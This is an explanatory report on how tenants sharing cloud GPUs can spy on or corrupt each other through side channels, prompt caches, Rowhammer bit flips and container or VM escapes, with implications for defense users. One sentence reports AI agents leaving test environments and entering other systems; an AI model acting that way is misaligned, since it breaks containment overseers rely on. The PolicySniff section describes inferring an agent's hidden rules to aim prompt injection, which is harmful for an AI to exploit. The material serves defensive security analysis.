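*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) described two more leaks between MIG partitions, this time on NVIDIA's GH200. The GH200 joins a 72-core main processor and a Hopper GPU in one module, so the GPU can use main memory almost as an extension of its own. This helps with language models whose KV cache outgrows the GPU's memory. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each region of main memory, and NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the GPU, moves data from frequently read regions into the GPU's faster memory.

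MIG partitions share these counters and the same driver. A neighbor's activity can therefore stop the attacker's data from moving when it otherwise would, through the counters, or delay the move, through the driver. The attacker can detect either effect by timing its own memory reads.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues assumed an attacker with ordinary user rights, working in its own container and MIG partition. They considered this the strongest separation available to tenants sharing a GH200, because NVIDIA does not yet offer virtual GPUs for machines with this type of CPU. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant its own driver. The researchers ran the experiments on GH200 machines from CloudLab, a research facility, and Lambda, a commercial GPU cloud.

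Two cooperating programs in different partitions could send about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with 1.5 percent of the bits wrong. A faster version reached 15,500 bits per second with about 5 percent wrong. The channel through the driver carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4 percent wrong, but only around half of the attempts succeeded. A planted program sending 8,500 bits per second could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a thirtieth of a second, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 30 years.

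The side-channel results were as follows.

| What the victim ran | What the attacker inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten GPU test programs | Which program was running | 94% accuracy |
| 25 of NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | Which program was running | Nearly 94% |
| 25 standard test programs on the main processor | Which program was running | Up to 89% |
| 20 language models | Which model was running | Up to 94% |
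| Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model | Number of tokens processed | Off by 4.6 tokens on average |

The result in the first row depends on the counters, and the other results depend on the driver. The researchers modified the ten programs before testing to use the kind of memory that the counters track, so the 94 percent result doesn't show that an attacker could recognize the unmodified programs. The driver leak needed no such change, and an attacker could use it to identify programs on the main processor even when the victim was not using the GPU. This makes the driver leak broader, because practically every tenant runs something on the main processor.

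The token estimate is based on narrower evidence, from 20 prompts run one at a time on a single model with a billion weights. It also covers the prompt and the answer together, so an attacker would not necessarily know the prompt's length.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could practice on one machine and attack another. They trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab and used it on recordings from Lambda, where the machine had different driver and software versions. It identified the right model 72 percent of the time, down from 94 percent but well above the 5 percent expected from guessing. An attacker would not need an exact copy of the victim's machine, although accuracy depends on the provider's setup.

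NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that NVLink, its fast connection between processors, is not shared between tenants who distrust each other. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that the attack works even if the attacker and victim do not share a physical NVLink connection. They added that on machines with several GH200 modules, tenants who share no connection could also disturb each other through the driver and memory management.

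The researchers have the better argument about NVLink, since the counters and the driver cause the leak. NVIDIA's other description is fair for what the attacker learned, which was the name of a program or the approximate length of a text, not its contents. The researchers suggest that the counters could reveal how many times a victim accessed memory, to within 5 percent, but leave this to future work. Coarse information may be harmless to a retailer, but even the timing of a military tenant's activity can be sensitive.

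### Leaks between tenants who take turns

Many providers time-slice the GPU instead of partitioning it, so each virtual machine gets the whole chip for a few milliseconds at a time. Two tenants never compute at the same moment, but one can leave traces that the other detects on its next turn.

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, NDSS security conference, February 2026) reports such traces in the address-translation cache. The researchers worked mainly with the NVIDIA A10, a common choice for virtual GPUs in public clouds. Their attacker is an ordinary cloud customer who controls only its own virtual machine, which shares a physical GPU with the victim's. Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr rent out machines of this general kind.

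The researchers could identify, with up to 91 percent accuracy, which web pages a virtual desktop user was viewing. In a second test, they detected opponents who should have been hidden from the player in the video game Counter-Strike 2. NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug, but told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would separate address translation better. These tests involved graphics rather than AI models, but they matter because the leak crossed the boundary between virtual machines, which is stronger than the boundary between containers in the GH200 tests.

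A program can also leak information through how long it holds the GPU on each turn. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran an unprivileged attacker program on the victim's GPU and measured how long other programs held the GPU between the attacker's turns. They tested three consumer GPUs, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. The attacker could tell which of 20 image-recognition models the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40 percent, and which of 200 popular websites the victim had opened in Google Chrome, with 92.84 percent accuracy.

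Kim and colleagues then ran other programs on the RTX 4090 at the same time, which is closer to conditions on a busy cloud GPU. The average F1 score for identifying models fell to 73.74 percent, and to 50.16 percent when the amount of background work during the attack differed greatly from the amount during training. The lower score is still ten times better than guessing, but an attacker who is wrong half the time would need to observe a victim repeatedly before relying on the answer.

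NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are difficult to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. It advised customers with sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing so that tenants who distrust each other do not share a GPU in this way. MIG should stop an attacker in another partition from measuring the length of the victim's turns. It does not stop the leaks that Gu et al. and Nazaraliyev et al. found between partitions, so a customer who uses MIG is still exposed, though probably less than before.

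*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later used the same timing method to obtain a more specific secret, whether an AI agent may take actions such as deleting files or sending messages without first asking a person. Operators often set this rule in the agent's hidden instructions. Knowing that an agent acts without asking would help an attacker choose a target for prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document or web page redirects the agent.

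The leak comes from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The choice of experts depends partly on the instructions the model has already read, so the same task can use different experts under different instructions. In software that runs each expert separately, the choice changes the timing of the computation.

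On one A100, the attacker identified which of two approval rules the agent was following with 94.17 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two rules), where guessing would score 50 percent. On tasks where both rules led to the same decision, the agent's actions revealed nothing about its rule, but the attacker could still identify it with 88.82 percent accuracy across the conditions tested.

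But the attacker already had the model, the wording of both candidate rules, the exact task and the order of the requests. The victim handled one request at a time, no third tenant was active, and attacker and victim shared either the whole GPU or a single MIG partition. The measurement also raised the victim's typical response time from about 2.5 seconds to 7.5 seconds, which an attentive operator would notice. Fu and colleagues ran the tests on agents they had set up themselves on research machines. The experiment shows that an agent's timing can reveal its instructions, but an outsider to a defense system would seldom have this much information beforehand.

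### Leaks between separate GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes contention inside the chip. But the GPUs may still be connected to each other and share main memory.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied the NVLink connections between GPUs in two older machines, one with eight P100s in the researchers' laboratory and one with eight V100s on Google Cloud. The paper first assumes that the attacker and victim use different GPUs inside the same virtual machine or server. Under that assumption, two cooperating programs could send about 70,000 bits per second, with 4.78 percent of the bits wrong. An attacker could recognize 18 scientific and AI programs with an F1 score of up to 97.78 percent. It could also identify which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was drawing with the Blender graphics program, with an F1 score of up to 91.56 percent.

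Zhang and colleagues also reported a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud, with an F1 score of 88.57 percent for identifying the characters. They rented one Google machine with four GPUs, created two virtual machines inside it and gave each of them two GPUs, so the test did not cross the boundary that Google maintains between its customers. The test shows that NVLink traffic can be visible from a different virtual machine when a connection joins the two sets of GPUs, but not that Google ever gives two customers GPUs joined in this way.

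The cross-machine attack relied on hardware counters that record NVLink traffic. NVIDIA released a driver update in 2019 that can restrict access to such counters, so the result also depends on whether the restriction is in force. Inside a single virtual machine, the attack on Blender still worked without the counters, with an F1 score above 83 percent. Zhang and colleagues left later NVLink generations, including those in machines that connect GPUs through switches, for future work.

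*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that information can leak between GPUs without a direct connection between them. The attacker rents one GPU in a server, with no special privileges, while the victim uses another. When the two GPUs exchange data with main memory, their requests can pass through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes. If the victim writes to many different parts of main memory, the attacker's own reads slow down. The researchers observed this effect between separate processes, containers and user accounts.

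The tests covered workstation and server GPUs from two NVIDIA generations, the RTX 6000 Ada and the Blackwell-based RTX PRO 5000 and 6000. The covert channel carried only 20 bits per second, but with almost no errors. The side channel was more informative and let the attacker estimate the length of a language model's answers. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, these estimates put the answers in nearly the right order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

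The attacker could sometimes also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5 percent. This works only for models whose refusals are reliably shorter than their answers. When it works, the attacker learns that the model treated the prompt as a violation of its rules. A general-purpose model might refuse some questions about weapons, so a series of refusals could hint at the kind of work a defense tenant is doing.

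The attack works only when the victim sends a steady flow of data to main memory, as happens when a model is too large for its GPU. Song and colleagues also tested it on vLLM combined with LMCache, software that companies use to run language models for customers. The traffic came in bursts, and the attacker learned nothing useful. Even under suitable conditions, the full attack succeeded on only about two-thirds of newly started victim programs. Placing the two tenants on different memory controllers reduced the attacker to guessing, so a provider can prevent this leak without giving every tenant a separate server.

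### Leftover memory

A tenant can also leave data in memory that the system fails to erase. The federal control SC-4 mainly addresses this risk. The next tenant can read the data directly, without the timing measurements or classifier needed to infer a neighbor's activity.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast working memory inside the chip. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a second program could recover about 181 megabytes of leftover data while a language model with 7 billion weights answered one question, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision. The researchers did not find the flaw on the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm GPUs they tested.

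Apple corrected the flaw in its newer A17 and M3 chips, but some older devices remained vulnerable. Qualcomm and Imagination released software fixes for some products. AMD planned a protective mode that administrators would have to turn on. Cloud tenants depend on their provider to do this and usually can't check whether it has.

Most AI clusters use NVIDIA GPUs, so LeftoverLocals probably affects few of them. But it shows that simply failing to erase memory can expose far more than the timing attacks do. This leak is also much easier to fix, because a provider can erase memory between tenants and test that the erasure works, whereas removing contention requires redesigning hardware or leaving some of it idle.

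### Prompt caches shared between customers

Many requests to a language model begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. Providers save work by keeping the KV cache for that text and reusing it when another request starts the same way. This technique, called prompt caching, makes the response start sooner and cuts costs enough that OpenAI charges 90 percent less for the reused part of a prompt on its recent models.

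If customers share a cache, a response that starts quickly suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker can use this to confirm a guess about someone else's prompt. The attacker needs only an account with the model service and doesn't have to rent a machine or arrange to share a chip. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defense, describes earlier experiments that went further and recovered the text of prompts from shared caches.

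In a February 2025 paper, researchers audited commercial services and found caches shared among all customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), most providers have since limited sharing to a single account or organization. Fahey tested this between November 12 and December 8, 2025, with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, and found no sharing between separate accounts when he used the services directly.

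Customers again shared cached prompts when Fahey reached the same services through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers through one account. By default, OpenRouter sent its customers' requests to each provider under its own credentials, so the provider treated them all as one organization. At Groq, every test of one customer's prompt against another's produced a match. At Fireworks, the difference in timing was far too large to be chance, and at OpenAI, 4.8 percent of the tests produced a match. Groq and OpenAI also included in their responses how much of a prompt came from the cache, so an attacker did not need to measure response times.

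The cache sharing stopped when each customer supplied its own credentials for the underlying provider, which is good evidence that OpenRouter's pooled credentials caused it. Fahey played both attacker and victim, using random text, so he showed that customers shared caches, but he did not read a stranger's prompt. He reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but had not replied further when he published.

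The finding matters for defense because the military often reaches commercial models through an intermediary. A portal such as GenAI.mil, which has millions of users, could identify itself to a model provider as a single customer. If it did, and if the provider kept one cache per customer, a user in one command might be able to test what users in another had asked. Whether GenAI.mil handles credentials or caches this way is not public. Outsiders could not exploit this directly, but they might be able to through a compromised account inside the department.

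The surest remedy is to give each user a separate cache. *Mirage* notes that this removes the interaction between users but gives up the savings from caching text they have in common. Those savings could be large for a portal with one long set of standard instructions. A provider could reasonably share the cache for those instructions, which are not secret from the portal's users, and give each user a separate cache for everything that follows.

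### What a neighbor could learn about a defense tenant

Activity is the easiest thing to detect, since an attacker can see that a neighbor is busy without knowing what program it is running. The attacker would still have to identify the neighbor, and the experiments show little about how to do that. For example, the signal might indicate that a neighbor is running a Llama model, but it would not show that the neighbor is the Navy.

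The attacker could often also identify the type of model. Gu and colleagues point out that this can help an attacker prepare inputs that exploit the model's known weaknesses, and can reveal the purpose of the work, because developers tune different models for different tasks. The method works best for public models, which anyone can download and record in advance. An attacker would have no recordings of a model that only the military possesses.

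Prompt and answer lengths are harder to obtain. The measurements work best on small models that handle one request at a time. The largest language model Song and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights. The models behind a service such as GenAI.mil probably are far larger, run on many GPUs and process many users' prompts together. A defense office that rents part of a GPU for its own small model is therefore more exposed to these measurements than a user of the department's main chat service.

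The experiments described here all started with attacker and victim already on the same hardware. None showed an attacker finding a particular customer in a production cloud, getting placed beside it and then spying on it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got their programs placed beside a target's in commercial clouds, including Google's, so this step is plausible. Placement would be much harder at IL5, where an attacker would first need access to a federal tenant's account. At IL2 and IL4, the difficulty depends on whether the provider puts different customers on one GPU, which providers rarely disclose.

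The lack of known attacks on real customers is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Most of these measurements would not show up in ordinary logs, and an intelligence service that succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

NVIDIA is unlikely to remove these leaks from current hardware with a software update. In its known replies, the company has acknowledged the findings, judged two of them not to be security flaws or bugs, and pointed to other isolation features or to newer chips. Providers will keep renting out Hopper GPUs for years because they are expensive and still useful. Until providers retire these GPUs, a defense tenant that considers its activity sensitive has to consider who else is using the machine.

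## Corrupting another tenant's data through shared GPU memory

A tenant on a shared GPU can sometimes change another tenant's data as well as observe its activity. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program with ordinary user rights can flip bits in another program's memory, and that such flips can eventually give it control of the host machine. The confirmed cases involve workstation and consumer cards, some of which cloud providers rent out. Nobody has reported these bit flips on the data-center GPUs that run most large models.

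### Rowhammer and error correction

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Accessing one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. The chip refreshes all its charges many times a second, but if a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. An attacker exploiting it accesses only memory they have permission to use, so the normal checks on who may write where do not stop the attack.

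Researchers described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014. Manufacturers then added circuits meant to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors early, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed these circuits.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is a second defense. It stores extra bits with each small group of data, apparently 16 bytes on NVIDIA's workstation cards. If one bit in a group flips, ECC corrects it. If two flip, ECC detects the error but can't repair it, and on these cards every program on the GPU stops until someone resets the GPU. Three flips may pass unnoticed, and ECC may change a bit that hadn't flipped.

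In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured a 3 to 10 percent slowdown in AI programs when ECC was enabled on these cards, along with a loss of about 6.5 percent of the memory. Many owners therefore leave ECC off.

### From a damaged model to control of the machine

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, which is common on graphics cards. They found only eight bits that would flip in the half gigabyte they searched, but these were enough to damage five image-recognition models that another program was running on the same GPU. In the worst case, one flip cut the accuracy of one of the models, ResNet50, from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent.

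A single flipped bit can do this because each weight was stored as a 16-bit number, in which some bits hold the digits and others hold the scale, as in scientific notation. Flipping the highest scale bit can multiply a weight by 65,536, and one weight that large can dominate the calculation. Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips. Two hit that bit and ruined all five models, while the other two hit the digits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

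The attacker and victim took turns on the GPU, with ECC turned off, and both programs had to allocate their memory through a specific library popular in AI work. GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to deception because an operator would quickly notice a model that gets almost everything wrong.

Three attacks that became public in April 2026 altered the GPU's page tables, the records of which memory each program may use (The Hacker News, 2026). A program that controls these records can read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

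In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) copied secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library while another program was using it. They also changed a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematics libraries, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero. The weights stayed intact, so an operator who compared them with a clean copy would find nothing wrong.

In *GDDRHammer*, which the US Air Force's research office helped fund, Hu, Brown and colleagues induced bit flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards but on none of eight cards from NVIDIA's newer Ada generation. On an A6000, their program gained read and write access to all of the host's main memory in an average of 63 seconds. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also took control of the host. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that they induced 1,171 bit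 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU switched off. This standard hardware protection limits which parts of the host's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Some common Linux setups leave it off by default. GPUBreach exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

All three attacks still needed ECC to be off, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

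### How GPUThor defeated ECC

The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach then attacked ECC itself. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the group produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The best earlier attack produced 758 per gigabyte in a comparable test on an A6000.

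Sometimes so many flips land close together that ECC can't correct them. The researchers found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips, although they searched only a quarter to half a gigabyte on each card. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triples. The researchers ran these tests with ECC off, so the counts are of errors that ECC would have failed to correct.

The team could test ECC directly only on the A6000, which it owned, because the cloud provider that rented it the other three cards gave customers no way to turn ECC on. On the A6000, ECC detected 94 errors that it could not repair and missed one. The GPU recorded the missed error as a successful correction, which would have misled an administrator reading the error count.

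With ECC on, the researchers then gained administrator rights over the host. Preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported this result for all four cards, but the researchers' paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The researchers also had that card to themselves and did not show how long the attack would take on a GPU that other tenants were using.

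The table shows which protections were on in each attack.

| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not tested | Ruined another program's model |
| GDDRHammer | Off | Off | Read and changed all host memory |
| GeForge | Off | Off | Took control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Took control of the host |
| GPUThor, using errors that ECC detected | On | Off | Took control of the host |
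| GPUThor, using the error that ECC missed | On | On | Took control of the host |

### One flipped bit in a shared prompt cache

A model that is wrong slightly more often may go unnoticed, unlike one that fails completely. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (November 2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura measured this kind of damage in the prompt caching of vLLM, serving software that keeps one copy of the KV cache for shared text in GPU memory and does not check it for damage. Every request that begins with the same text reads that copy, so one flipped bit can affect all of them.

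The researchers flipped the bits in software rather than with Rowhammer. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and chose bits they could flip without turning its answers into nonsense. The table shows the results for one of the two bit positions they tested, and the other gave nearly the same figures.

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
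| Programming problems | 13% | 0.29% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Most of the changed programming answers were still correct, while more than half of the changed trivia answers were wrong. Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway.

The reasoning result is less serious than it looks. Processing the questions in different batches made 1.5 percent of the answers wrong even with no flipped bit. About half of the harmed answers also lacked a required closing mark, which a simple format check would catch, but the rest looked like ordinary mistakes.

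Yamamoto and Matsuura also told the model to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips at one bit position, it refused as instructed but then added a medical claim. This happened on only two of the 89 requests, so it is weak evidence that a flip can undermine a model's rules more generally.

A real attack would require that the GPU use GDDR6 memory, that tenants who do not trust each other share it without hardware partitioning, and that the bit flip go undetected. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that the A6000 and A4000, as some clouds rent them out, meet all three conditions. But nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can place a flip in a long-lived shared cache.

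The maintainers of vLLM declined the researchers' report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. That is a fair judgment for large services, which mostly run on other hardware. But the fix causes a negligible loss of speed. In earlier work, the same researchers had vLLM check each cached block before using it, and this caught all 120 flips they introduced.

The finding also points to a risk in sharing one cached copy of the standard instructions on a portal such as GenAI.mil. A damaged copy would affect every user whose requests read it, and in one large provider's records, cached blocks of this kind stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

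### How NVIDIA's guidance changed

In July 2025, after the GPUHammer attack, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered workstation and data-center GPUs from several generations, and that Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into their memory chips turn it on automatically. The advice was sound at the time because ECC stopped every GPU attack published before GPUThor.

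NVIDIA issued a new notice on August 21, 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarized it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as sufficient. The company also tells customers to turn on the IOMMU and verify that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which tenants share GPUs. It recommends data-center products for customers who need more assurance. OSG warned that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

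The GPUThor results mostly support the advice about the IOMMU. Of the 95 errors that got past correction on the A6000, 27 were suitable for taking over the host. ECC had detected 26 of them, and the researchers could use those only with the IOMMU off. The one that ECC missed worked with the IOMMU on. But the IOMMU protects the host's memory from the GPU, not one tenant's data from another tenant on the same card.

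According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers go further than NVIDIA and advise providers not to share a physical GPU between tenants who distrust each other. This is the safer policy for the affected cards because a complete fix requires new hardware. They planned to release their attack code on November 15, 2026, which would make the attack easier for others to repeat.

### Workstation cards and data-center GPUs

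The evidence is strong for the workstation cards. Three research groups flipped bits on A6000s, and one did so on nearly every A6000 it tried. Cloud providers rent out at least two of the affected models.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tried GPUThor on the A10, L4 and L40, which also use GDDR6 memory and are common in data centers. Jin and colleagues detected traces of another tenant's activity on the A10, so a GPU can leak information between tenants even if no one has shown it to be vulnerable to Rowhammer.

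The GPUs that train and run the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor. In tests on GPUs with this memory, GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also says that GPUThor's methods produced no flips on the HBM2e devices tested. None of the GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GPUThor experiments included an H100 or a newer data-center GPU.

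These negative results are reassuring but do not prove that HBM is safe. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on test equipment outside a GPU. On the A6000, GPUHammer found about 16 flips per gigabyte in 2025, and GPUThor found more than 114,000 in 2026, mainly because its attack was better. A GPU that resists today's attacks may therefore not resist later ones.

The Next Web cited another report that GPUThor's method of taking over a host could still work on the A100. The paper says only that the A100 uses the same general kind of ECC, so three bit flips in the wrong place could get past it too, but nobody has produced those flips on an A100.

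Hardware partitioning should also help. Lin and colleagues reasoned that MIG would stop the GPUHammer attack because it gives tenants separate sections of memory. The Toronto group listed the effect of MIG on GPUBreach as unknown. The A6000 and A4000 do not support MIG, so a provider that wants to separate tenants in hardware on these cards has to give each tenant a whole card.

### Which defense tenants are exposed

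Most users of the DoD's large AI services are probably not exposed to these attacks. The models behind services such as GenAI.mil are almost certainly too large for one workstation card, and Google runs Gemini mostly on TPUs, which none of these experiments tested. Providers seldom disclose which GPUs serve defense customers, so this is an inference from the size of the models.

A small office or contractor is more likely to be exposed. An A6000 costs much less than a data-center GPU and can hold a model with tens of billions of weights if each takes one byte. At IL2 and IL4, the other tenant on the card could be a private company, while at IL5 it would have to be another federal tenant. Where the customer rents the whole host, as with IL5 virtual machines in Microsoft's US Gov regions, no other tenant shares the card.

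The risk also depends on how the provider shares the card. According to Lin and colleagues, GPUBreach does not work when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because NVIDIA turns off a memory feature that the attack needs. Containers don't have that protection. An attacker who takes over the host could reach other tenants' containers even if each tenant has its own GPU, as after any other container escape. The GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GPUThor experiments did not cross from one virtual machine to another.

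Running untrusted code is still unsafe when a tenant rents a whole GPU, because the attacks on the host work without a second tenant. An office that installs a malicious software package on its own A6000 could lose control of the machine.

An attacker needs much less to stop a defense tenant's work than to corrupt its data. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, GPUThor caused about one crash an hour, and each crash ended every program on the card. Lin and colleagues estimated that repeated attacks would keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The A100 and later data-center GPUs can confine such an error to the program that triggered it, so other tenants' programs should keep running.

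## Failures in the software and administration that keep tenants apart

An attacker must get onto the same machine as another tenant before timing its cache accesses or flipping bits in its memory. The intruders known to have harmed government cloud customers used other methods, mostly exploiting faulty software and stolen credentials. These methods get around the software, permissions and staff that a provider relies on to keep tenants apart.

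| Boundary | What it does | What an intruder can reach if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Keeps programs apart while they share one host's kernel | The host and every other container on it |
| Virtual machine | Gives each tenant what looks like its own computer | The host and every other virtual machine on it |
| Control plane | Creates, changes and deletes resources | Everything it manages, on any number of hosts |
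| Identity system | Confirms who each user is | Everything the impersonated user may open |
| Administrators | Maintain all of the above | Whatever their permissions cover |

A failed control plane or identity system can expose even customers who pay for their own hardware.

### Containers that share a GPU host

AI developers usually package their programs in containers, which cannot use a GPU until other software connects them to the host's driver. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit normally makes this connection. The toolkit does part of this work with full privileges on the host, before all of the new container's restrictions take effect, so a bug at that stage can give the container control of the host.

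Researchers at Wiz, a company that sells cloud security software, found two such mistakes. The first, listed as CVE-2024-0132 in the public catalog of software flaws, let anyone who controlled a container's contents reach all of the host's files and then take over the host. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases, an attacker could fully take over a cluster that several tenants shared through Kubernetes, the software that distributes containers across many machines. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google product that providers add to containers for stronger isolation, although the last step of the takeover did not work without changes on some systems.

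The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, also gave a malicious container full control of the host. The researchers demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2025 and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA rated the severity of both flaws 9.0 out of 10. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that many managed GPU services at all the major cloud providers rely on the toolkit, and estimates that this flaw could have affected thousands of organizations. A customer who exploited it could have stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware.

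NVIDIA patched the first flaw in September 2024, then discovered that the patch was incomplete and released a full fix, version 1.17.4, early in 2025. It fixed the second flaw in July 2025, two months after the contest. Systems that connect containers to GPUs by a newer method avoided the first flaw, but in older versions of the toolkit, only those systems had the second.

Neither Wiz nor SecurityWeek reported any attack that used these flaws outside research. Wiz warned that a malicious container could arrive through a public repository or a deceived developer. A defense office could therefore have brought one into its own cluster, even if the cluster had no other tenants and no internet connection.

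In July 2024 Wiz reported that its researchers had gained administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster of SAP AI Core, a service where companies train and run models on their business data. The researchers had started as an ordinary customer with permission to run their own training jobs. They could read other customers' private AI files and the credentials those customers used for accounts at AWS, Microsoft and other clouds. SAP had relied heavily on the restrictions around each training job, and once the researchers got past these, they could use several internal systems without authenticating.

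Wiz reported the problems to SAP in January 2024. Its researchers got around SAP's first fix within two weeks, and SAP had corrected all of them by mid-May. Wiz said that no customer data was compromised. The researchers found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face and Replicate, which host other people's models.

Wiz concluded from this work that containers "are not a strong security barrier." It advises providers to assume that any container has an undiscovered flaw and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers. Wiz profits from concern about cloud security, but it does not sell virtual machines, and two critical flaws in the same toolkit within a year support its advice. The advice matters most at IL2 and IL4, where a defense tenant may share a host with a private company. A provider that separated the two only with containers would struggle to show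 that it met IL4's requirement for strong virtual separation.

The program that breaks out may also be an AI agent run by a tenant with no hostile intent. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is harder to escape than a container, but escapes still happen. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws in VMware's hypervisors and said it had information suggesting that attackers were already using them. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights inside one virtual machine take control of the host.

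Companies and government offices often use VMware in their own data centers, while AWS, Google and Microsoft mostly run their own hypervisors. The VMware flaws are therefore better evidence about privately run clusters than about the largest public clouds. They still show that attackers find it worthwhile to develop virtual machine escapes, even though these are among the more expensive attacks.

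Sharing a GPU adds software to this boundary. To divide a card among several virtual machines, a provider installs an NVIDIA program called the Virtual GPU Manager on the host. Each tenant's virtual machine sends requests to that program, so a hostile tenant can look for flaws there too. NVIDIA's security bulletin of January 2025 described one such flaw, CVE-2024-0146, with a severity score of 7.8. A malicious virtual machine could corrupt the manager's memory and might then be able to run its own code on the host or tamper with data.

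A provider can avoid that program by assigning each GPU to a single virtual machine. The provider still has to trust the hypervisor and, as the Rowhammer takeovers of host machines showed, the hardware that limits which memory a GPU can reach.

### The breach of the Air Force's Cloud One

Hackers reached the control plane of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, according to a Reuters report of November 27, 2026. The Air Force began the project in 2017 to provide computing for the whole Air Force in one place. Cloud One gives Air Force offices a common way to buy and manage services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and owns no data centers itself.

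The platform had roughly 1,300 customers in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract*. They include an application that keeps the medical records of military dogs, another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations, and a command system that collects air defense radar data from across North America. Another customer is a database that security teams search for signs of hackers. It is not publicly known whether the intruders touched it, but anyone able to alter its records could have hidden their activity.

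The intruders got into the control plane by exploiting a software vulnerability, according to one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). The source compared the control plane to a universal remote. In theory, the intruders could have used their access to check which aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going. Reuters could not establish whether they did, who they were, which vulnerability they used or whether they took any data.

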